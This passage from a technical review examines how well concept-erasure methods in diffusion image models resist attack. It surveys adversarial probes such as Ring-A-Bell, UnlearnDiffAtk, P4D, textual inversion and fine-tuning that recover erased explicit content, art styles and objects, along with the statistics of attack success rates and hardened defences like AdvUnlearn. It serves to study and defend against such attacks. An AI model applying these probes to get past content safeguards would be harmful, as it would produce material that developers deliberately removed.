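A learned embedding can carry more information than a few tokens but less than a full latent, and Pham and colleagues tested whether one such vector could supply a concept the model had not learned. They first compared how well textual inversion worked on concepts that were well represented in Stable Diffusion 1.4's training data and on concepts that were probably absent from it. They then trained two small diffusion models from scratch on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, using every digit for one model and leaving out one digit for the other.

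In both experiments, textual inversion worked significantly worse when the training data contained little or none of the concept. If a learned embedding could supply any concept by itself, inversion should have worked equally well in both digit models. The results therefore support using learned embeddings as evidence, including those that Han and colleagues found on the original model.

"Significantly worse" still allows the vector to supply some of the concept, and a result for digits may not carry over to dog breeds. A model trained without springers would still have learned related spaniels, and a vector might combine their features into something that a classifier labels a springer, even if no vector could produce the missing digit. The digit control is therefore strongest for concepts with few close relatives and weakest for the narrow concepts that developers often want to erase. A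 better control for the springer would use a model trained without a breed that has equally close relatives.

RECORD makes it even harder to tell whether a recovered style came from the model or from the input. Beerens and colleagues found inputs that produced Van Gogh's style near almost every starting point, in both original and erased models. We would expect many such inputs if the erased models had kept the style and lost only its link to the painter's name. But the searches that adjusted the whole encoded prompt could change 59,136 numbers, and the original model's predictions guided them through the loss. An input space that large might contain inputs that produce almost any style near almost any starting point, whether or not the model had learned that style.

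To tell these explanations apart, a tester could run the same search for a painter whose work appeared only after the model was trained, using target images from another model trained on the painter's work. If RECORD reproduced Van Gogh's style but not the new one, the better explanation would be that Van Gogh's style survived erasure. If it reproduced both, its 99.8% success with encoded prompts would mostly reflect how much control the search had over the model's output.

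The token version of RECORD is stronger evidence, although it succeeded less often (64.0% on ESD). A 64-token prompt can hold at most about 1,000 bits, and the model has to process it as text. The prompt could still describe the style indirectly through brushwork, colours and subjects, so the model might be assembling a Van Gogh-style image from knowledge the developer meant to keep.

### Restoring a concept by fine-tuning

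Fine-tuning changes the weights, so it can supply a concept more directly than any input can. *Erased or Dormant?* (2025) uses brief fine-tuning to restore erased concepts, to test whether erasure removes a model's capacity to generate them or only suppresses it under certain conditions. It argues that if the edit had left no usable trace of a concept, brief fine-tuning should not be a practical way to recover it. Earlier work found that a few samples can revive a concept, which Weng and colleagues likewise take as a sign that erasure mainly disrupts the link between text and image.

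Fast restoration alone is weak evidence that a concept survived erasure, because people routinely teach diffusion models new objects and faces from a few pictures. A more useful test compares how quickly the erased model learns the concept with how quickly a model that never knew it does. A network with random weights is a poor baseline because it would first have to learn to draw anything at all, so almost every erased model would look as if it had retained the concept.

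Suppose instead that both models can draw dogs in general, but only the erased model has ever seen springers. A tester would fine-tune both on the same pictures and count the updates each needs before half of its images show the breed. If the erased model took 50 updates and the other took 500, the difference would be strong evidence that the erased model had retained some trace of the breed. If both took about 50, the fine-tuning alone would explain the result.

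### A model retrained without the concept

The decisive comparison for every probe in this section is with a model retrained from scratch on the same data with the target concept left out. The tester would run the same probe with the same budget on both models. If p_e and p_r are the success rates on the erased and retrained models, p_e − p_r measures how much more often the erased model produces the concept.

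Suppose TINA+ recovers the tench from 75% of pictures on an erased model. A rate of 70% on the retrained model would mean that the probe supplies nearly all of what it appears to recover, while a rate of 5% would mean that the erased model retains much of the concept. The 0% rate from an untrained network doesn't help distinguish between these possibilities.

Removing captions that contain "tench" from the retrained model's training data would leave pictures of the fish under other names, while removing every picture of a fish would take out too much for the model to be a fair control. Stable Diffusion 1.4 also uses CLIP's text encoder, which OpenAI trained separately, so a retrained U-Net would still receive text vectors that place "tench" near other fish. The tester could keep the same encoder in both models if the claim is only about what the U-Net has retained. Several training runs would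 be better than one, because two models trained on the same data can respond differently to the same noise.

Retraining Stable Diffusion for each erased concept would be too expensive for most researchers, but they could answer much of the question with smaller models. The digit experiment by Pham and colleagues provides two of the three models needed, one trained on every digit and one trained without a particular digit. A researcher could make the third by erasing that digit from a copy of the first with a method such as ESD, then test both the edited copy and the model trained without the digit using inverted noise, completion, learned embeddings and fine-tuning.

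## Measuring success: detectors, budgets, seeds and statistical bounds

Comparing an erased model with a retrained one is fair only if both success rates measure the same thing, and published rates often don't. For Ring-A-Bell prompts meant to elicit explicit images from ESD models, Eval-Learn's *Eval-Unlearn Leaderboard* lists a success rate of 0%, Hsu and colleagues measured 35.8%, and *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues, 2026) reports 45.7%. These tests used different erased models and prompts, but also different detectors and numbers of images per prompt.

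### What an attack success rate estimates

Mansi, Marzari and Leofante define the attack success rate (ASR) for a set A of adversarial prompts as

ASR = (1/|A|) Σ D(f(p))

Here the sum runs over the prompts p in A, f(p) is the image that the erased model generates from p, and D is 1 if the detector finds the target concept and 0 if it doesn't. The formula uses one image per prompt. That image depends on the starting noise, so each prompt has a probability of success, q_p, and the ASR estimates the average of q_p. If success instead means that at least one of K independent images shows the concept, the ASR estimates the average of 1 − (1 − q_p)^K, by the repeated-tries formula from the discussion of BEAP.

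Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, liken comparing these two quantities to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another. They argue that two rates are comparable only if they estimate comparable quantities and each validly measures its own quantity.

Chouldechova and colleagues take their examples from attacks on language models, but the arithmetic is the same for images. In one published comparison, an attack that picked the best of 392 responses to each request succeeded on 89% of requests, while another, with one response per request, succeeded on 31%. To measure the effect of repetition alone, Chouldechova and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B Chat 160 requests with no attack and drew 50 responses to each with highly random sampling. At least one response counted as a success for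 83% of the requests. The best of 17 attack methods had a reported success rate of 88% on the same model, although with a slightly different judge.

They also varied how randomly the model chose its words. Over most of the range, the one-try rate stayed at about 20% while the best-of-49 rate climbed. More randomness had raised many requests from almost no chance of success to a small chance, which becomes a large one over 49 tries. Two erased models with the same one-try rate could therefore have very different success rates when a tester makes many attempts.

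### Rates without a probe

A probe's success rate means little without the detection rates for the same concept without probing. Komaei Koma and colleagues list how often an image classifier recognised ten objects in pictures from the original Stable Diffusion 1.4. It recognised French horns 99.6% of the time but cassette players only 15.6%, because the model generates them badly, the classifier recognises them badly, or both. A probe that reached 15% on an erased model would therefore nearly match the original model's rate for cassette players but fall far below it for French horns.

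The baseline also varies between models. On 200 prompts for explicit content with 20 images each, the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 failed in 85.2% of images, and ESD reduced this to 12.8%. The original FLUX.1 [dev] failed in only 38.9%, and the erasure method EraseAnything reduced this to 25.1%. EraseAnything's failure rate is about twice ESD's, and the gap is larger relative to the original models, with EraseAnything at 64% of the original rate and ESD at 15%.

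The last two rates are baselines from the earlier experiments: the erased model's rate when given the concept's name, and the original model's rate when given the probe's input.

### The detector and its threshold

Suppose a detector finds the concept in a share T of the images that contain it, and wrongly reports it in a share F of the images that don't. If the true rate is α, the expected success rate is

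T α + F (1 − α)

A classifier might recognise 90% of springers (T = 0.9) and mistake 5% of other pictures for springers (F = 0.05). If an erased model draws a springer in 2% of its images, the expected reported success rate is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98 = 6.7%, and about three quarters of the reported successes are false alarms. If the model draws a springer in 60% of its images, the expected reported rate is 56%, and missed springers outnumber false alarms. Lowering the classifier's threshold raises both T and F, so it finds more real recoveries but also reports more false ones.

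A tester who knows T and F can solve the equation for α. But T and F can change from one erased model to the next. The classifier is more likely to make mistakes when an edit turns springers into other spaniels than when it turns them into landscapes. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems have the same true rate of 50% and a judge is 80% accurate on both, yet the expected scores are 60% and 46%, because the judge makes more false positives than false negatives on the first system and the reverse on the second.

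Degraded image quality can also lower detector scores. When Komaei Koma and colleagues added increasing amounts of random noise to generated images, NudeNet's average confidence that they were explicit fell from 0.77 to 0.25, although the content was the same. An edit that degrades image quality could therefore lower the success rate without removing the concept.

The same team measured explicit content in images from six models with two detectors and human annotators. The table gives the percentage of images that each detector and the annotators flagged. EAP and ACE are two more fine-tuning methods.

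| Model | OpenNSFW2 | NudeNet | Human annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 85.2 | 67.5 | 90.0 |
| UCE | 33.5 | 17.2 | 49.7 |
| EAP | 28.6 | 9.9 | 37.0 |
| Receler | 17.3 | 6.3 | 33.0 |
| ESD | 12.8 | 5.3 | 24.0 |
| ACE | 12.3 | 5.7 | 24.6 |

The methods rank in almost the same order in all three columns, so any column would do for a rough ranking, but the columns differ on how much explicit content each model still produces. The annotators found more than four times as many explicit images from ESD as NudeNet did. The results still differ after dividing by the original model's rate. ESD kept 8% of the original's explicit output according to NudeNet, 15% according to OpenNSFW2 and 27% according to the annotators. The annotators saw images from 100 prompts instead of 200, which could account for part of the gap, but their rate for the original model was only about five percentage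 points above OpenNSFW2's.

### Changing only the starting noise

Any user can resubmit a prompt and get an image from new starting noise. Komaei Koma and colleagues, several of whom also developed BEAP, tested how often this brings back explicit content. They ran each of 200 prompts with one fixed seed, the number from which the software generates the starting noise, and then with 20 other seeds. For the prompts that produced no explicit content with the fixed seed, they also measured how often it re-emerged in images from the other seeds. They used OpenNSFW2 to classify the images. All figures are percentages.

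| Model | Failures with one fixed seed | Failures with 20 seeds | Re-emergence after passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 84.5 | 85.2 | 70 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 76.0 | 81.1 | 55 |
| UCE | 35.5 | 33.5 | 25 |
| MACE | 30.5 | 30.9 | 22 |
| Receler | 19.5 | 17.3 | 12 |
| ESD | 14.0 | 12.8 | 7 |
| ACE | 14.0 | 12.3 | 4 |

Komaei Koma and colleagues call this probabilistic forgetting and warn that testing with a fixed seed creates an illusion of safety. Their most striking figure, 55%, comes from Forget-Me-Not, whose edit had mostly failed with the original seed. For the edits that worked better, the warning holds for individual prompts. A UCE model that passes with a given prompt will fail about a quarter of the time with the same prompt and a new seed.

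The warning applies less to the overall rate, which hardly changed between one seed and 20. The rate also hardly changed in the study's Ring-A-Bell test on ESD, from 46.0% with one seed to 45.7% with 20. With 200 prompts, a fixed seed gives a reasonable estimate of the average rate for a single try, but it cannot show which prompts are safe or how many would fail if a user kept trying. The study reports the share of images that failed, but not the share of prompts that failed at least once in 20 tries, which would directly measure the effect of repeated attempts.

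The figures show that failures cluster. With the fixed seed, ESD failed on 28 prompts and passed on 172. Those 172 prompts, at 20 images each, had a 7% re-emergence rate, or about 240 failures. If both counts come from the same 20 seeds, the other 270 of the 510 failures must come from the 28 prompts, which therefore failed on about 48% of their images.

Because of this clustering, 4,000 images provide much less information than 4,000 independent tests. A standard correction divides the number of images by 1 + (K − 1)ρ, where K is the number of images per prompt and ρ is the correlation between results from the same prompt. For ESD, ρ is about 0.4, so the 4,000 images provide as much information as roughly 465 independent ones. When the number of images is limited, using more prompts usually gives a more precise average than using more seeds per prompt.

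Komaei Koma and colleagues attribute re-emergence to how developers train an edit. Training draws starting noise at random, and as the edit takes hold, most of that noise no longer produces the concept. The model learns little from the resulting images, and noise that still produces the concept comes up too rarely. Their method instead draws 20 starting noises for each update, generates an image from each, and trains on the four images in which a classifier finds the concept most clearly. Re-emergence fell from 7% to 2% for ESD, from 12% to 6% for Receler and from 25% to 10% for EAP. These results fit their explanation, but training on the clearest failures might help even if the noise did not cause them.

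### How success grows with the budget

Trying new noise is the simplest way to use a larger query budget. Mansi, Marzari and Leofante tested the effect of larger budgets when the tester also searches for prompts. They used ESD, UCE and TraSCE separately to suppress sexual content in SD-Turbo, a version of Stable Diffusion that needs only a few denoising steps. TraSCE steers each generation and leaves the weights unchanged. They attacked all three resulting models with MMA-Diffusion, Ring-A-Bell and P4D at budgets of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 adversarial queries, with five random seeds per budget.

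| Method | ASR at 100 queries | ASR at 10,000 queries | Top of the range across seeds at 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0% | 8% | up to 20% |
| UCE | 0% | 65% | up to 80% |
| TraSCE | 0% | 60% | up to 80% |

A test with 100 queries would have given all three models a perfect score. At 10,000 queries, ESD was clearly ahead of the other two, and none of the curves had levelled off. Three budgets are too few to predict where the curves would flatten, so the result at 10,000 is not an estimate of the most an attacker could achieve.

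It is less clear what counts toward the budget. ASR is an average over prompts, so 100 times as many prompts of the same kind would make it more precise without raising it. The larger budget must therefore have allowed longer searches or more tries per success. Ring-A-Bell also sends no queries to the erased model during its search, so "query" cannot mean the same thing for all three attacks.

The main experiment in the same paper adds to the doubt. With at most 500 prompts per concept, MMA-Diffusion succeeded 48.3% of the time against UCE on SD-Turbo, averaged over hateful, sexual and violent content. If a query were one prompt, that result would be hard to reconcile with the 0% success rate at 100 queries. The budget experiment is good evidence that a success rate depends on effort, but a black-box tester can't use it to decide how many images to request.

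A tester who finds nothing can still put a limit on the average. If n independent images all fail to show the concept, then with 95% confidence the true rate is below the value of p that solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

The limit is 3.0% for 100 images and 0.03% for 10,000. It covers only inputs drawn in the same way as those in the test, and it assumes that the detector makes no mistakes.

### A certificate for an erased model

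Mansi, Marzari and Leofante propose a bound that allows for detector errors and covers a continuous range of embeddings around the concept instead of a list of prompts. They call it a certificate. For each concept, they train three simple classifiers (logistic regressions) on prompts that involve the concept and on neutral prompts. The procedure then works as follows:

1. The weights of one classifier, rescaled to length 1, give a direction d along which embeddings of concept prompts differ from neutral ones.
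2. The procedure takes the embedding x of a prompt about the concept and moves it along that direction, to x − s(x·d)d. The number s sets the distance. If x = (4, 3), d = (1, 0) and s = 0.25, the new embedding is (3, 3).
3. A second classifier decides whether the new embedding still carries the concept. If it doesn't, the trial counts as a steering failure.
4. If it does, the erased model generates an image from the embedding and fresh starting noise.
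5. A third classifier decides whether the image shows the concept.

Let p_steer be the probability of a steering failure and p_image the probability that an image shows the concept when steering has succeeded. The overall probability is then at most

p_steer + p_image

This is cautious, because it treats every steering failure as if it had produced the concept.

Neither probability is known exactly, so the certificate adds a margin to each estimate using Hoeffding's inequality. For n independent results between 0 and 1, the inequality limits the chance that the true average exceeds the measured one by ε or more to exp(−2nε²). To keep that chance below δ, the tester needs

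n ≥ ln(1/δ) / (2ε²)

For the text measurements, the authors chose a margin of 0.5 percentage points and δ = 0.001, which requires 6.908 / 0.00005, or 138,156, samples. For the images, they chose a margin of 1.5 points and δ = 0.004, which requires 5.521 / 0.00045, or 12,270, samples. The error rates of the embedding and image classifiers also need their own estimates and margins, with the same settings.

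Any of these four estimates could be wrong by chance. By a union bound, the chance that at least one is wrong is at most the sum of the separate chances, here 0.001 + 0.001 + 0.004 + 0.004 = 0.01. The final bound therefore holds with 99% confidence.

The worked example certifies violent content on SDXL-Turbo with nothing erased. Its bound of 73.7% breaks down as follows.

| Part of the bound | Percentage points |
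|---|---|
| Steering failures | 26.8 |
| Images in which the classifier found the concept | 15.8 |
| Error rate of the embedding classifier | 13.4 |
| Error rate of the image classifier | 13.7 |
| Four sampling margins | 4.0 |
| Total | 73.7 |

Only 15.8 points of the bound come from images. An edit that prevented all of those images but left the other terms unchanged would still have a bound of 57.9%. With classifiers this inaccurate, the certificate could not show whether an erasure was excellent or mediocre.

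### How much the certificate guarantees

The theorem bounds an average over the embeddings near the concept. If 5% of them always brought the concept back and the rest never did, a bound of 6% would be correct, but an attacker who found one of the 5% would succeed every time. Mansi, Marzari and Leofante write that their bound holds uniformly over the neighbourhood, which is more than the theorem proves.

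The sample sizes are also less impressive than they look, because each concept in the main experiment has 600 validation prompts, and each prompt supplies about 230 steered embeddings and 20 images. The authors reply that Hoeffding's inequality requires independent trials, not different prompts, and that each trial has its own random steering distance and starting noise. This is right if the claim covers only those 600 prompts and the embeddings near them. For a claim about other prompts for the same concept, the number of prompts matters more than the number of trials.

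The worked example used 714 prompts. Counting each prompt as one observation widens the margins from 0.5 and 1.5 points to 7.0 and 6.2, and raises the bound from 73.7% to about 96%. This may still overcount the independent observations for styles and celebrities, because a language model wrote those prompts by paraphrasing short templates.

The allowance for classifier errors could also be too small, making the bound too low, if it uses an error rate from ordinary labelled prompts. The procedure chooses steering distances close to the point at which the embedding classifier's output changes, where a classifier is usually least reliable.

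The main experiment compares the certified bound with measured attack rates in 36 cases, covering six erasure methods, three kinds of concept and two base models. The bound was higher than every attack rate in 32 cases and lower than at least one in the other four. For instance, P4D recovered painting styles from a MACE model 50.2% of the time, against a bound of 42.7%. Mansi, Marzari and Leofante suggest that these attacks used nearly meaningless strings of text that lie outside the neighbourhood the theorem covers. Such prompts would not contradict the theorem, but anyone who can prompt the model can still use them.

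The 32 cases in which the bound was higher are weaker evidence than they seem. The certificate exceeded the attack rates by about 16 percentage points on average, and the authors interpret this gap as leakage that the attacks missed. But an upper bound can also exceed an attack rate because it is loose, as it was in the worked example.

The tabulated bounds also appear to omit some of the error. The lowest is 5.1%, for UCE on ten painting styles. Sampling margins account for 4.0 points of that, which leaves 1.1 points for steering failures, leaked images and both classifiers' errors. But the two classifiers' reported accuracies on SD-Turbo, 94.2% and 93.1%, imply errors of 5.8 and 6.9 points. Adding the margins gives a minimum bound of 16.7%, even with no steering failures or leaked images. The same sum for SDXL-Turbo gives 16.4%. Six of the 36 bounds are below these minimums.

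The more likely explanation is that the table omits the classifiers' errors, although classifiers for some concepts may instead be much better than these accuracies suggest. Adding the errors would raise the bounds by about 12 to 13 points. This would eliminate all four cases in which an attack beat the certificate, but it would also make the certificate look considerably looser everywhere else.

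The certificate requires the text encoder and a model that accepts modified embeddings, so developers can run it, but not black-box testers who have only a prompt box. It took 25 minutes on one GPU, compared with 114 minutes for P4D. Its most useful lesson for black-box testing is that a low measured rate should be reported with an upper limit and a description of the inputs to which that limit applies.

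### What eval-unlearn standardises

Much of the variation between published rates comes from differences in set-up that a shared tool could remove. Mansi, Raghavan and colleagues built the eval-unlearn library for this purpose. All its techniques run on the same base model except Safe Latent Diffusion, which uses a variant of it. Its nine metrics include success rates for ordinary I2P prompts, Ring-A-Bell, MMA-Diffusion and P4D. The others measure image quality, how well images match their prompts, and whether unrelated concepts survive. In *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark*, Moon, Lee and colleagues (2024) had earlier criticised evaluations for concentrating on removal and image quality while neglecting wider side effects.

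Each run saves its scores and all its settings under an identifier that depends on the configuration, so readers can check whether two results come from the same version of the edit. Uncertainty about this has affected comparisons of ESD since 2023. The library also fixes the version of each technique and rejects invalid settings before a run begins.

A shared tool can still give meaningless scores if its detector doesn't recognize the erased concept. According to the Eval-Learn documentation page *ASR P4D*, the library's P4D test uses NudeNet with a threshold of 0.45 for nudity and a classifier called Q16 with a threshold of 0.9 for all other concepts. Q16 detects inappropriate images, so it cannot tell whether a picture shows a springer or imitates Van Gogh. A tester checking whether an object or style has been erased needs a different detector.

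The I2P test in Eval-Learn discards its images once the detector has scored them, so nobody can check the result with a second detector or human annotators. Such checks made a large difference for ESD. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that researchers often cannot correct measurement problems afterwards unless they have kept very detailed records.

The public leaderboard, which covers only nudity, also seems to rest on small samples. Every Ring-A-Bell score is a multiple of 10%, which suggests about 10 prompts, and the MMA-Diffusion scores fit multiples of one twelfth, which suggests about 12. Eight of the twelve techniques score 0% against Ring-A-Bell. With ten prompts and no successes, the 95% upper limit on the true success rate is 26%, so a score of 0% is not evidence that a technique is safer than one that scored 10% or 20%.

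ESD, TraSCE and Concept Steerers score 0% on all three listed success rates. They also have the three worst scores on FID, which measures how much a set of generated images differs statistically from real photographs, so some of their apparent safety may come from general damage to the images. Eval-Learn includes no row for the original model, so readers cannot tell how many of the prompts would have worked before erasure.

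The library does not cover most black-box probing. Its nine metrics include neither Han and colleagues' tests of embeddings from the original model nor BEAP's rewriting of prompts in response to images.

### What a black-box result should report

Readers could compare black-box results across studies if testers reported the following:

- The rule for what counts as the target concept, such as whether any brown-and-white spaniel counts as an English springer.
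- The base model, the erasure method and its exact settings, with the erased model's accuracy on unrelated concepts and its image quality.
- What the tester could submit and see, and whether the erased model's images influenced any choice, including prompt length or the selection of one embedding from a set.
- Four success rates: the concept's name and the probe's input, each on the original and the erased model.
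- The number of prompts, the number of images per prompt and the rule for counting a success. Rates after 1, 10 and 100 images are more informative than a single figure, especially next to a control that uses plain rewordings and the same number of images.
- The seeds, with both the share of images that showed the concept and the share of prompts that produced it at least once.
- The detector and its threshold, with its rates of missed concepts and false alarms on hand-labelled images from each model. If the probe used a detector to guide its search, a different one should judge the result.
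- The raw counts and a confidence interval that treats the prompt, not the image, as the independent unit.
- The images themselves or, where publishing them would cause harm, the detector's score for each one, so that others can apply a different threshold.

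## Whether more robust erasure methods survive black-box probing

Newer erasure methods are designed to withstand probing, and the best of them resist almost every prompt prepared in advance. They are less effective when a tester searches for prompts using the hardened model itself, and new kinds of probe have recovered concepts that several of these methods had erased.

### Training against an attacker

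ESD trains on the concept's name, so a probe can succeed by finding an input the training never covered. Adversarial training, a technique from image classification, adds such inputs to the training. Zhang, Chen and colleagues applied it to erasure in a method called AdvUnlearn, described in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2024). Several of them had also developed UnlearnDiffAtk.

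AdvUnlearn alternates between an attack and an erasure. Let θ₀ be the original model's weights, θ the weights in training and c the concept's name. The inner attack looks for an input c* that makes the current model respond as the original model would to the name:

c* = argmin over c′ near c of the average of ‖ε_θ(z_t, c′, t) − ε_θ₀(z_t, c, t)‖²

The outer erasure then trains the model against that input:

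min_θ ℓ_ESD(θ, c*) + γ · average of ‖ε_θ(z_t, r, t) − ε_θ₀(z_t, r, t)‖²

Here ℓ_ESD is the ordinary ESD loss with c* in place of the name. The second term keeps the model's predictions close to the original's on a set of harmless prompts r, and γ sets its weight. In practice, one round works like this:

1. The attack places a random vector in front of the name and adjusts it for 30 gradient steps.
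2. The erasure makes one update against the result, using five of the 243 harmless prompts.
3. The next round starts a new attack on the updated model, for 1,000 rounds in all.

AdvUnlearn alternates between finding adversarial inputs and altering the model, and keeps only the altered model. Han and colleagues' adversarial search alternates between the same two steps, but the tester keeps the inputs instead.

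Zhang and colleagues tried several versions on explicit content. Lower FID is better.

| Version | Part of the model trained | UnlearnDiffAtk success (%) | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | None | 100 | 16.7 |
| ESD | U-Net | 73.2 | 18.2 |
| Adversarial training without harmless prompts | U-Net | 43.5 | 26.5 |
| AdvUnlearn | U-Net | 64.8 | 19.9 |
| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder | 21.1 | 19.3 |
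| ESD | Text encoder | 3.5 | 59.1 |

Adversarial training of the U-Net increased robustness but lowered image quality, and the harmless prompts restored the quality but removed most of the robustness. Training the text encoder instead gave a much better balance between robustness and quality. The last row shows that a model can also resist attack because the edit has badly damaged it.

AdvUnlearn is slow to train because it runs an attack in each training round. Each round took 79 seconds on one workstation GPU, or about 22 hours for the whole run. Using a one-step attack cut this to 12 seconds per round but raised UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate against the trained model from 21.1% to 28.9%.

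Because the final version doesn't change the U-Net, developers can use its text encoder in related models. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, this lowered UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate from 95.7% to 16.2%. But anyone who holds the weights can also put the public encoder back and recover the original model exactly.

### Erasing more than the name

AdvUnlearn still builds its attacks around the concept's name. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, argue that a single word may sit far from the centre of the concept. They compared the model's noise predictions for one explicit-content word with those for four related words. Erasing the first word with ESD greatly changed the prediction for its closest synonym but had a limited effect on the other three.

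Their method, also called AEGIS, therefore searches for an embedding c′ that should lie nearer the centre. It minimises

‖ε_θ₀(z_t, c′, t) − ε_θ(z_t, c, t)‖² + ‖ε_θ₀(z_t, c′, t) − ε_θ₀(z_t, c, t)‖²

so the original model's response to c′ has to resemble both models' responses to the name. AEGIS then runs ESD with the direction of c′ as the one to steer away from. It uses no harmless prompts. To limit the damage, it increasingly removes the part of each update that would carry the weights further from their original values.

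UnlearnDiffAtk recovered explicit content 52.1% of the time without the new target and 8.5% of the time with the full method. The target clearly helps, but this doesn't show that it lies at a centre. The measured distances cover five words for one concept, and a target that keeps changing during training might help wherever it lies.

Diversified Unlearning varies the wording instead. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *A Concept is More Than a Word*, have a language model write about 20 prompts that place the target in everyday settings, and they keep only those that reliably produce it. (This is a different group from the Pham and colleagues who recovered springers with learned embeddings.) To erase the springer, a developer might pair "a springer running on a beach" with "a dog running on a beach" and train the first to give the second's result. If k is the setting, the loss is

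average over k of ‖ε_θ(k + name) − ε_θ₀(k + replacement)‖²

The main robustness comparison tests one existing fine-tuning method, AP, with and without the varied prompts. Adding them reduced the rate at which 77-token Ring-A-Bell prompts succeeded in producing explicit content from 54.5% to 39.0%. Another test used prompts for ten erased celebrities and added noise during generation. A vision-language model scored the images' resemblance to the celebrities at 39.6 out of 100 with AP alone and 14.9 with the varied prompts.

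The improvement was much smaller on prompts that described the video-game character Mario without naming him, where the resemblance score fell only from 38.1 to 33.8. This makes sense because the training prompts vary the setting but nearly always keep the name. To cover many descriptions of a concept, a method would also need to train on descriptions that leave out the name.

### Removing weights and features

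If an edit only redirects words, other words may get round it. Chavhan, Li and Hospedales (2024), in *ConceptPrune*, set weights to zero in the U-Net's feed-forward layers, which process the image without taking text directly. For Van Gogh's style, they run the original model on pairs of prompts such as "a cat in Van Gogh style" and "a cat", and score each weight by

|W_ij| · ‖h_j‖

where h_j is the activity that reaches the weight. A weight of −0.5 with an activity of 6 on the Van Gogh prompts and 2 on the plain ones would score 3 and 1. ConceptPrune removes a weight if its Van Gogh score is among the highest in its row and exceeds its plain score. In most cases, scores from the first ten of 50 denoising steps were enough. The removed weights make up about 0.12% of the model.

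UnlearnDiffAtk recovered Van Gogh's style from the pruned model 2% of the time, compared with 32% for ESD, and churches 22% of the time, compared with 60% for ESD. Explicit content was harder to remove. The pruned model produced 85% fewer explicit images than the original on Ring-A-Bell prompts and 96% fewer on MMA-Diffusion prompts, but UnlearnDiffAtk still recovered explicit content 64.8% of the time.

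A single neuron may respond to several unrelated things, so removing it can damage more than the target. ConceptACP, the method that Xiahou and colleagues propose in *Concept Acupuncturist*, tries to separate these with a sparse autoencoder. This is a network that rewrites a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a list of thousands, many of which correspond to recognisable visual elements. The method has three steps:

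1. It finds the features that are much more active on prompts with the concept than on prompts without it, and picks the cross-attention block where the difference is greatest.
2. It multiplies those features by a negative number (−9 for churches) and calculates what the block would then output.
3. It trains the block to produce that output by itself, then discards the autoencoder.

Because of the third step, nobody can undo the edit by detaching the autoencoder. Someone could do that with SAEUron, an earlier method that keeps its autoencoder attached during generation.

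Xiahou and colleagues tested robustness on SDXL-Turbo with the transferred UnlearnDiffAtk prompts described earlier. The table gives the percentage of prompts that still produced the target in four denoising steps.

| Target concept | ConceptACP, ordinary prompts | ConceptACP, transferred prompts | ConceptPrune, ordinary prompts | ConceptPrune, transferred prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh's style | 37.5 | 8.0 | 33.9 | 3.5 |
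| Church | 29.6 | 15.9 | 78.4 | 15.9 |
| Parachute | 54.0 | 21.7 | 78.8 | 12.5 |

ConceptPrune looks robust on churches only because the transferred prompts are weak. When prompts asked for a church openly, the edited model still drew one 78.4% of the time. This test therefore gives no useful evidence that either method resists probing for objects and styles. ConceptACP erased explicit content well, failing on 2.4% of ordinary prompts, but searching for prompts on the edited model would be a much better test of whether that content is gone.

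### Black-box and white-box tests on the same models

The fairest comparisons run both kinds of test on the same hardened model. *SPEED* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this for explicit content. Its method, also called SPEED, builds on UCE's one-step calculation but allows only edits that leave a list of preserved concepts almost exactly unchanged. If a preserved concept's text vector is (1, 0) and the target's is (1, 1), an edit that acts only on the second number changes the target and leaves the preserved concept alone. A hardened version also edits the model to resist adversarial inputs.

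The table gives success rates as percentages. FID here compares ordinary images before and after the edit, so its values can't be compared with those for AdvUnlearn above. CPE, like R.A.C.E., uses adversarial training.

| Erasure method | Ring-A-Bell | MMA-Diffusion | UnlearnDiffAtk | FID | Time to erase (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 39 | 38 | 80 | 38.6 | 1.2 |
| SPEED | 20 | 24 | 75 | 37.8 | 3.6 |
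| RECE | 18 | 20 | 65 | 40.4 | 1.5 |
| R.A.C.E. | 21 | 29 | 47 | 42.7 | 2,910 |
| MACE | 5 | 4 | 67 | 52.8 | 55 |
| SPEED, hardened | 0 | 1 | 45 | 39.5 | 4.5 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0 | 0 | 21 | 57.2 | 15,860 |
| CPE | 0 | 1 | Not reported | 48.2 | 500 |
| Receler | 1 | 7 | Not reported | 40.3 | 5,560 |

Every model tested with both the prompt sets and the white-box search, UnlearnDiffAtk, did worse against the search. Hardened SPEED and AdvUnlearn looked almost perfect and equally good on the two prompt sets, but UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded more than twice as often against SPEED as against AdvUnlearn. The prompt sets also put some methods in the wrong order. For example, MACE did far better than R.A.C.E. on both sets but worse against the search.

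CPE and Receler have no white-box figure because both erase concepts with added modules. Li and colleagues argue that anyone with the weights can exploit these modules to bypass the erasure, and they mark both methods as unable to defend against white-box attacks. This objection is decisive for a released model, because the rest of the network still has its original weights, but it doesn't apply to a hosted service, where users cannot access the modules.

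A tester can also leave the module attached and search for an input that gets past it. When the *AEGIS* comparison tested Receler this way, UnlearnDiffAtk recovered explicit content 64.8% of the time and Ring-A-Bell 20.4%.

Li and colleagues also tested a style and an object.

| Erasure method | Van Gogh: Ring-A-Bell | Van Gogh: UnlearnDiffAtk | Van Gogh: P4D | Church: Ring-A-Bell | Church: UnlearnDiffAtk | Church: P4D |
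|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 42 | 36 | 62 | 58 | 60 | 70 |
| RECE | 40 | 52 | 84 | 42 | 54 | 62 |
| Receler | 38 | 36 | 62 | 36 | 50 | 56 |
| AdvUnlearn, U-Net version | 30 | 38 | 58 | 30 | 58 | 62 |
| STEREO | 24 | 30 | 48 | 18 | 28 | 42 |
| AEGIS | 10 | 12 | 36 | 8 | 6 | 28 |

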